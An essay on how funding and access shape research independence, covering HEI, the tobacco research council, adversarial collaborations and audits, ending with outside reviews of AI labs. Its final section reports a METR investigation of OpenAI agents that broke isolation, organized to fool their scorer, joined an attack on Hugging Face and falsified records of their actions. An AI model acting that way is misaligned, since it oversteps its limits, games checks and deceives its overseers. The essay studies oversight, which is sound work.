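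HEI's hardest assignment was to arrange an independent reanalysis of a study it had not funded. In 1993, Harvard researchers led by Douglas Dockery published a study that had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that people in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, died at 1.26 times the rate of people in the cleanest, Portage, Wisconsin. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society when it proposed strict limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised participants confidentiality, but it asked HEI to arrange the reanalysis.

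HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and gave it full access. The team first checked samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates against the data files, and reran Dockery's calculations. Then it tried other statistical models and looked for explanations the first researchers might have missed. In 2000 it reported a ratio of 1.28, almost the same as the original. But it also found that the link was stronger among people with less education, and that in the Cancer Society's data sulfur dioxide was associated with deaths as well.

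Carmakers kept helping to fund HEI after it confirmed the case for tighter rules. A later correction went against the EPA. An HEI-funded study of 90 American cities had found that daily deaths rose by 0.41 percent for a given increase in particles. In 2002 the researchers discovered that their software settings had inflated the figure, and HEI published corrected analyses that lowered it to 0.27 percent. HEI therefore has evidence on the findings test from results unwelcome to carmakers and from results unwelcome to the EPA, while most research bodies lack evidence from both sides.

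HEI does worse on the survival test. If the EPA left, the carmakers would have little reason to stay, because research they funded alone would convince few people. But this mutual need also protects HEI, since a sponsor that left over one result would lose the credibility it gains from joint funding and make its opponent look honest. HEI is still at risk if a sponsor stops caring about credibility or runs out of money. The EPA provides half of HEI's core support, and the White House wants to cut the agency's budget.

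American cigarette companies founded the Council for Tobacco Research in 1954 in response to evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. With help from a public relations firm, they promised in newspapers across the country to pay for independent research. The council gave out roughly $300 million over four decades. A scientific advisory board of respected outsiders chose the ordinary grants, so the council's formal structure was much like HEI's.

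Many of those grants paid for sound basic research on cancer and other diseases, but little of it tested whether smoking was harmful. In 1991 Michael Cummings and colleagues published a survey of 77 scientists with council grants, nearly all of whom believed smoking was addictive and caused serious disease. The companies kept denying both in public, and they didn't need the scientists to agree with them as long as the council's existence suggested that the question was still open.

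The council also funded studies through a second channel, called special projects, which bypassed the advisory board. Company lawyers chose these studies, often to produce evidence or witnesses for lawsuits and hearings. In the 1970s, Freddy Homburger's council-funded experiments produced cancer in hamsters exposed to smoke. He later said that the council had pressed him to describe the tumors in milder terms and that he then lost his funding. The council closed after the tobacco companies settled lawsuits with American states in 1998.

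### What separated them

Both bodies had a board of eminent scientists, so a board clearly wasn't enough. HEI's sponsors wanted different answers, and any attempt by one to steer the research would have alarmed the other. The tobacco companies competed for customers but agreed about what the research should show. HEI also had no private way to bypass its committees. It studied the question its sponsors were fighting about, whereas the council had every reason to avoid the disputed question in its own field.

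| | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A regulator and the industry it regulates | Cigarette companies | AI companies and private donors | Governments, AI companies and private donors |
| Do the payers want different answers? | Yes | No | Mostly no | To some extent |
| Who chooses the projects | Outside scientists | Outside scientists, and lawyers for special projects | The fund's managers, with advice from a mixed committee | AISI staff make a shortlist, then a panel and a board decide |

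The AI Safety Fund is the labs' own pooled fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Part of the money came from philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt. The fund pays for research on how to better test AI models for dangerous abilities. This question matters, so the fund's choice of topic compares well with the tobacco council's.

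The fund's structure is weaker than HEI's. No regulator pays into it, and Tallinn, the donor most likely to want a different answer from the labs, was an early investor in Anthropic. The advisory committee mixes independent experts with people from AI companies. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund, but the Forum took over after Meridian closed in 2025. There is no sign that the Forum has buried a result, but a researcher who plans to show that the labs' safety tests don't work would be applying to the labs' own association.

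The fund is also tiny. Its original $10 million is less than a tenth of 1 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses last year, which were more than $12 billion according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

The Alignment Project comes closer to HEI's model, since it has public money and a panel separate from the staff who help applicants. It could come closer still if funders were barred from adding their own scoring or publication terms and people outside AISI drew up the shortlist. A second committee could also publish a critique of each finished project, as HEI's does. These changes would cost very little compared with the £27 million in grants.

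### A levy on AI labs

A lab can stop paying into a voluntary pool. A levy would make payment compulsory, so no lab could punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing its money or gain an advantage over more generous labs by giving nothing. A levy of 1 percent on operating expenses would raise at least $120 million a year from Anthropic alone. That is more than three times the Alignment Project's total funding and more than four times the budget that NIST wants for CAISI.

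Existing proposals do not go this far. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* in 2024 for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but the companies would still choose how to spend their own share. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue, but he meant it to soften the effects of lost jobs.

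The UK now funds gambling research through a mandatory levy. Gambling companies used to make voluntary donations toward research and treatment, and chose how much to give and to whom. Since April 2025 they have had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they win from customers. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, with a fifth going to research, which the national research funding agency distributes. Companies no longer choose which researchers get their money, though it's too early to know whether the research has become more critical of the industry.

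Compulsory payment doesn't guarantee independence. The cigarette companies also paid by formula, in proportion to their sales, but this didn't make the funding independent because they controlled where the money went. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance targets with the industry. An AI levy with a similar renewal date would give the labs a regular chance to bargain over what it pays for. Writing the rate into permanent law and giving the money to a board whose members serve fixed terms would be safer.

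A levy would also tie research funding to the AI industry's fortunes, as donations of AI shares do. A reserve built up in good years would help, as long as the board didn't invest it in AI companies.

The harder problem is finding a funder to fill the EPA's role. HEI works because it balanced a regulator that wanted clean air against an industry that wanted affordable rules. A government that hopes to dominate the AI market, or owns stakes in AI companies, is partly on the labs' side. Insurers might be a better counterweight. American car insurers, which lose money when cars crash, have long funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have embarrassed many manufacturers. Companies that insure businesses against AI failures would have a similar reason to want to learn about dangers early. But insurers care about the losses they have to cover, and their policies would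 probably exclude the largest disasters, which many AI safety researchers worry about most.

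## Can opponents who do research together correct for shared funding?

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree, before seeing the results, on what each possible result would mean. This balances the researchers, whereas the Health Effects Institute balances sponsors who want different answers. An adversarial collaboration could help a field that has one dominant funder, because it requires opponents who really disagree but not a second funder.

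### Kahneman's method

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that opponents do research together instead of exchanging critiques and replies in journals. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tried this on a dispute over how people reason about a description of a woman called Linda. They called the approach new, but an *Erratum* (2001) in the same journal acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar.

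Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described Linda as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman believed people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group. Ralph Hertwig suspected many of them had misread the word "and". When someone says "we invited friends and colleagues", the guests include people who are only one or the other.

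Kahneman and Hertwig agreed to ask how many of 100 women like Linda belonged to a group, with different people judging different groups. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which should rule out the misreading, and predicted the error would disappear. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted the error would remain. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. After the first experiment, each man could add one experiment of his own.

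| Average estimate out of 100 women | First experiment | Hertwig's experiment | Kahneman's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

People make the error when their average for either combined group is clearly above their average for bank tellers. The first experiment supported Kahneman. Its participants had also judged an unrelated group, high school teachers. Hertwig's experiment dropped this extra item, and the error disappeared with his wording. Kahneman's experiment added five extra items, and the error came back. None of the three had expected this pattern.

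Kahneman and Hertwig wrote separate conclusions. Kahneman considered the misreading theory refuted by two of the experiments, but admitted that Hertwig's result had completely surprised him. Hertwig conceded that misreading had mattered less than he thought, and argued that a researcher could make the error appear or disappear by choosing the extra items. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) later repeated the test with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's replication database entry, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, lists the outcome as mixed. The error appeared for Linda, with no support for the misreading theory, but did not appear for a second character, James.

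The protocol that Mellers and colleagues recommend has these main rules:

1. The opponents design a first study together. Each names results that would change his or her mind, at least a little, and says in advance how he or she would interpret an unwelcome result.
2. The arbiter writes the predictions down, so that nobody can misremember them later.
3. Everyone accepts that the first study won't settle the matter, and each side may propose one more.
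4. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with only one of the opponents if the other stops cooperating.
5. All of them sign one article. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, with the length fixed beforehand.

The rule about data does the most to limit a sponsor. If a company paid one of the opponents and disliked the result, it could not suppress the study by telling its researcher to withdraw. The rule doesn't help if the company also pays the arbiter and can stop paying.

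### A test of two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium used the method on a much larger scale to compare two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. The theory's supporters locate consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. Stanislas Dehaene champions global neuronal workspace theory, in which people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to that broadcast.

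Both camps worked with neutral researchers to find predictions on which the theories differed. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan two years before *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They recorded brain activity with MRI scanners in 120 people, magnetic sensors in 102, and electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients with epilepsy.

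| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | At the back, with nothing to add from the front | The front must hold it too | Both regions distinguished faces from objects, but the front gave little or no sign of which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image stays on? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it goes | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back stayed active for the image's duration; none of the 655 at the front showed the predicted pair of responses |
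| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, throughout | The back and the front, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory; an exploratory one suited the workspace theory better |

Neither theory did well in the tests. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, which the researchers didn't find. Workspace theory predicted a second response at the front when the image disappeared, since the person's experience had clearly changed. Ferrante and colleagues didn't name a winner and left readers to weigh the evidence.

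Each camp emphasized the results that favored it. Tononi's side wrote that the results supported its claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. It suggested that the synchrony was missing because only 12 electrodes lay in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. It also complained that the analysts had chosen electrodes by looser rules than the registered ones. Dehaene's side pointed out that the front of the brain had responded when an image appeared, as it had predicted. It added that participants had plainly seen every image, so the study could not test its theory's most central prediction.

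The complaint about the selection rules deserves an answer, because it concerns a departure from the agreed plan. The objection that every image was visible is weaker, because Dehaene helped design the study and could have raised it before the data came in. Readers can tell these objections apart because the opponents planned the study together, whereas in an ordinary dispute each side would have run its own experiment and reported a success.

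The study tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, and Ferrante and colleagues warn that theorists in both camps could respond to a failed prediction by changing the location and keeping the mathematical or computational core. The camps were not completely separated from the data, either. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the consortium's own history of the project, lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of integrated information theory and as a lead investigator at one of the sites that recorded from patients.

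Cooperation within the project did not calm the wider field. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes 2023 as a low point in relations between supporters of different theories. That September, after the first results came out, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. But some of the opponents have kept working together. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026), Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Tononi, plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

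### Team B

In 1976 the CIA let outsiders compete with its analysts, but the contest lacked most of Kahneman's rules. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the yearly National Intelligence Estimate understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's study of bomber bases, had accused the CIA of the same mistake, according to a magazine article quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*.

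William Colby, the CIA's director, put off the board's plan in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. Three outside groups, together known as Team B, examined the data that the government's analysts had used. Two worked on technical questions. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, worked on Soviet objectives. The board helped choose the members.

Pipes's group wrote in its report, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), that its mandate was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates implied. Like a lawyer, the group had to find the best argument for a conclusion that the board already favored, whereas Kahneman's opponents had to say what would change their minds. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976)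 records that Pipes handed out a board member's letter on the purpose of the exercise. He also hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a former senior official who had been warning about Soviet power since 1950.

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined the procedure without judging who was right about the Soviet Union. The committee supported the idea of outside criticism and praised the technical groups, which had argued productively with the agencies' analysts. But it found that the choice of members for Pipes's group had "predetermined" the outcome. The board and the CIA had agreed that the group would write alternatives to the current estimate, but it spent much of its time attacking old ones. The agencies had also sent fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents, and someone leaked a garbled, one-sided account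 to the press.

Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that anyone who wants to know why past estimates went wrong should ask people who doubted them. He pointed out that in 1962 such a panel would have consisted of skeptics about the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles that never existed. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of two estimates without asking which was more accurate.

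Wallop's objection is a good one, and the later evidence is mixed. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and it had about 235. In 1989 a CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast Soviet nuclear forces would modernize, so the estimates that Team B considered too mild had mostly been too alarming about new weapons. But *Team B*, an encyclopedia article, quotes a defender who thought that Russian sources had proved the group right on "all the key issues", though he admitted that it had made mistakes. Team B could have been right that Soviet officers planned to fight and win a nuclear war but wrong about what their country could build.

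The missing safeguards mattered most where the evidence was thin. Team B found no proof that the Soviet navy could track submarines without sound, but still suggested that it might have deployed such a system. Under Kahneman's rules, Pipes would have had to say beforehand what evidence would count against him. An arbiter whom both sides trusted would have recorded his answer and kept the exercise to its agreed task. The Senate committee wanted future panels to include a broad range of experts, but a broad panel with no agreed test could still end in a vague compromise.

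### Opponents on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute brought opponents on AI risk together in April and May 2023. An earlier forecasting tournament had found large disagreements between specialists and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in such tournaments. The new project had 22 participants, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The half who were concerned about AI were all specialists, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters.

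The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something close to it) by 2100. The groups ended almost as far apart as they began, with the concerned group's median falling from 25 to 20 percent and the skeptics' rising from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would most change people's minds, and considered only those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether an organization such as METR would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, close the gap between the groups by only about 5 percent, or one percentage point out of 20.

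A crux can matter to both sides and still leave them with very different estimates, as an invented example shows. A concerned expert puts the risk at 20 percent. She sees a 25 percent chance that the crux will resolve "yes", which would raise her estimate to 35 percent, while "no" would lower it to 15. On average she expects to stay at 20, since 0.25 × 35 + 0.75 × 15 = 20. A skeptic sees only a 5 percent chance of "yes", so he expects her estimate to average 0.05 × 35 + 0.95 × 15 = 16 percent. Each expects the evidence to correct mostly the other's estimate, and even after a "no" she would put the risk at 15 percent.

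The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years was 30 percent, and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Severe harm included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the most thought-provoking results. Much of the disagreement was evidently about how soon the harm might happen, which the figures for 2100 alone would not show.

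Kahneman and Hertwig could run another experiment when they disagreed. No experiment can test claims about the year 2100, so the project could only record what the participants believed and what they said would change their minds. The institute called its 2024 report an exploration of the method's "potential and pitfalls". The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), mentions only the "limits".

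A less formal exchange began in April 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years and soon far surpass humans. The same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. After the two groups had criticized each other's work, members of both wrote a joint article about what they agreed on.

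Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until much more capable systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if they came soon. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a company secretly and rapidly accelerating its AI research. Both favored more openness and auditing. A lawmaker could use this list, because neither group had an obvious reason to flatter the other. But the groups had no arbiter and no joint test, so the article clarified their dispute about timing but gave them no agreed way to settle it.

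### Who paid, and who chose the question?

| Exercise | Who paid or commissioned it? | Who chose the participants? | Who set the specific tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogitate | Templeton World Charity Foundation | The project's organizers, with leading supporters of both theories | Both camps and neutral researchers |
| Team B | The US government, at the advisory board's request | The board and the CIA | The board and the CIA set the topics; there was no agreed test |
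| Forecasting Research Institute | The institute, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving | The institute | The institute set the main question; participants helped find the cruxes |

Adversarial collaboration helps guard against slanted interpretation, though more by exposing it than by preventing it. Tononi's and Dehaene's camps still interpreted the same results in their own favor, but anyone can compare those interpretations with the predictions they signed beforehand. Critics could argue that the method does nothing about the sponsor's choice of question.

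A sponsor that pays for a dispute and lets the opponents design the tests gives up some control over the details. The opponents in the Linda study, for example, ended up investigating the effect of extra items, which neither had planned to study.

The sponsor still controls the subject. The Templeton World Charity Foundation is funding a series of contests between theories of consciousness, of which Cogitate was the first. PsyPost cites one review that lists 22 neurobiological theories and a broader one that lists more than 200. The two that Cogitate compared were sensible choices because they were among the most prominent, but the many theories outside the series get no such test. The AI risk project likewise dealt with a danger that Coefficient Giving already paid people to study, and the skeptics spent two months on it. The project left out critics who thought that AI's worst effects would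 be on wages or policing. The full report acknowledges comments from Karnofsky, Coefficient's former director. That doesn't mean he changed the findings, and disclosing his comments was better than keeping them private.

Shared funding does the most damage where the opponents agree. Two grantees of the same donor may argue about whether dangerous AI will arrive in five years or fifty, while both assume the donor is right to put AI risk ahead of other causes. Neither has a reason to propose testing that assumption. Green made the same complaint about RAND's analysts. At least one of the opponents should therefore be someone who could easily do without the donor's money, such as Narayanan, a Princeton professor who doesn't need a safety grant to keep his job.

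An AI safety funder could also give up some of its control over the research question. Suppose an AI lab claims its new model does not hide dangerous abilities during tests, and an outside researcher doubts it. The funder could pay an arbiter in full at the start, so it could not withdraw the money after a bad result. The lab's researchers and the skeptic would agree on one test, and each side could then add another that neither the funder nor the lab's managers could veto. The final article would list every test that either side proposed and the lab refused to allow. This list would be useful evidence for the questions test.

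The work would have to move much faster than Cogitate did. Its organizers first met in March 2018 and published in April 2025, and few AI labs will still be selling the same model after seven years.

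## Who can review an AI lab's work without depending on it?

An outside reviewer can examine an AI model in weeks, before the lab replaces it. But the lab usually chooses and pays the reviewer, and decides what the reviewer may see. The best evidence on the effects of changing these terms comes from factories in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in the state of Gujarat sued the government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to have yearly audits by outside firms. An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board.

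Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, under rules that were strict on paper. Audit firms had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, but plants paid about $480 on average, and some reports sold for $200 to $300. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

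Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test a different system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to new rules for 2009 and 2010.

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
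2. A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised, paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 per plant. This covered real measurements and left a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and her co-authors call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per plant and the least accurate quarter $700.

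Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, but in the back-checks, 59 percent were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent fell just under the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the back-check readings.

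Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old rules were false passes. The new rules cut this to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the result can't be explained by better firms joining the new system. Many of these auditors could report honestly once they had an incentive to, which is some evidence against the view that working closely with clients inevitably leads auditors to see things as their clients do.

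Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28 percent cut. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the difference look larger, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

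The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power or water in more than 70 percent of cases, compared with less than 10 percent when a reading was only slightly over. Honest reports changed a plant's behavior where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because there were too few plants to test each one separately and every plant under the new rules got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A flat fee alone would still let plants shop for a friendly auditor. With random assignment but no back-checks, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it got. Back-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be rehired. Reported pollution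 jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own, but that comparison wasn't randomized.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her co-authors belong, describes this as the state adopting the tested reforms. But 3ie, which helped pay for the experiment, found that the on-site back-checks were still missing in 2019, and suggested that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might be the reason. So the state is now using an untested combination of reforms, without the back-checks that would show whether it works. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar rules but did not adopt them.

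### Facebook and the 2020 election

A plant in Gujarat risked closure if it failed to submit an audit, so it had a strong reason to let an auditor in. By contrast, researchers who want to study a technology company from the inside usually need the company to invite them.

Meta paid for a 2020 study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election, but the academics who worked on it took no money from the company. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 more researchers. The academics also appointed their own public relations team and had the final word on methods and conclusions. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) credits them with "full operational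 and intellectual independence".

The project's rapporteur, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, was there to judge whether that was true. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings and interviewed 41 participants. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project had "independence by permission" and others should not copy it. He explained why to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

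Meta kept the raw data, and its staff ran the analyses while the academics checked the code. The company could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. It allowed experiments that switched off existing features but not ones that required new features, so the academics could not test a redesigned Facebook that might have been less divisive.

The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. In one case, Meta refused a request from academics for data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the academics could have used network data, because another team on the project was using some. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

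Meta's staff also influenced which papers came first. They recommended starting with certain experiments, which they told Wagner they expected to show the smallest effects. These experiments were also the quickest to analyze, so there was an innocent reason to begin with them. The first four papers appeared in July 2023, and many headlines treated them as good news for Facebook. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to evidence that the platforms' key features did little to cause polarization. Wagner and the journal *Science* both thought he had overstated the findings. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected.

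In 2024, critics also pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's usual feed during an experiment comparing it with a feed in date order. The published paper had not mentioned the changes. A company that runs the platform can alter the comparison group even if it takes no part in the analysis.

Participants in the project have defended it. They said they had the final say over the conclusions, as the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say* notes beside Wagner's objection. In González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two of them reject a different group's charge that the project let Meta control how it coded variables. They agree, though, that companies have too much power over access to data. Some of those involved also warned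 against using the project as a model, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*

Both sides can be right, because the academics decided what to write but Meta decided which data they could write about. The problem was access to data rather than money, since refusing Meta's pay did not get them the raw files. Many academics get such files by temporarily joining the payroll. The work has also been slow. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), for which the project studied more than 60,000 users and removed political ads from some users' feeds, came out more than five years after the election.

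### What can reviewers of AI labs see?

Outside reviewers of AI models also depend on the labs for access. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, they typically get only the access that any paying customer has, and labs rarely let them examine training data or internal documents. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' own association, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" to supplement the labs' internal ones. In practice, that leaves the lab to decide when an outside assessment is appropriate.

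METR refuses money from AI companies, which protects it from one kind of pressure, but it still needs the companies to give it access. A lab can't dismiss a civil servant, but government institutes such as AISI also need the labs' agreement to examine unreleased models. Britain and others hope that the institutes' work will encourage people to use AI. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls outside evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union.

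Two groups are trying to agree on minimum standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a standard that covers independence, access and transparency. AVERI, an institute founded by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, has proposed principles for audits and four levels of assurance. The levels range from an audit over a limited period to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the levels to judge how much to trust an audit, and a customer or insurer could demand a higher level. But a standard doesn't force a lab that prefers a weaker audit to let an evaluator in, and an evaluator that insists on the standard may lose the job to one that doesn't.

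Reviews of an AI lab are harder to publish than reviews of a factory, because some details of a test could help a criminal build a weapon or let future models train on the answers. UK AISI summarizes a Canadian government institute's proposal that evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold things like datasets on biological weapons. This is sensible, but someone has to judge which details are dangerous and which are merely embarrassing, and for now the lab often does.

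### An investigation inside OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how much a lab would let outsiders publish about its own serious failure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's account. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

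OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organized projects to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack. Agents also worked out how to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

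METR also disagreed with OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive. OpenAI first said the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many had already found a way to generate the answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. This matters for preventing another attack, because better protection of the answers would not have removed the motive METR described.

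OpenAI let METR publish these findings even though they were plainly embarrassing for the company. It also supplied over a thousand unredacted transcripts and brought the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data or pointed out gaps in it. Under the findings test, this is better evidence than most of what we have on AI labs, although OpenAI had already admitted the attack. It is too early to say whether METR will face a lasting penalty.

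The terms were much less favorable to METR than the outcome suggests. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover, and the scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans for repairs. METR could therefore study the agents' conduct in detail but had no mandate to judge the company's. An independent inquiry into a factory explosion would normally cover what the managers had known, so the case does worse on the questions test.

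OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR did secure one useful protection, a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This lets a lab withhold sensitive information but makes it hard to hide that the omission affects the conclusions. Other evaluators could ask for the same clause without compromising anyone's security.

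METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models. It discloses this, and it could hardly have read so many long transcripts without AI help. But it would be better if someone else paid, because an investigator who gets computing from the company under review can work only as long as the company keeps supplying it.

In a footnote to its report, METR writes that it knew the report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. Few bodies admit such pressure in the document it influenced, and the admission makes METR easier to trust. It also shows that refusing money doesn't remove sponsor dependence, since METR would survive without OpenAI's cooperation but could not do this kind of work.

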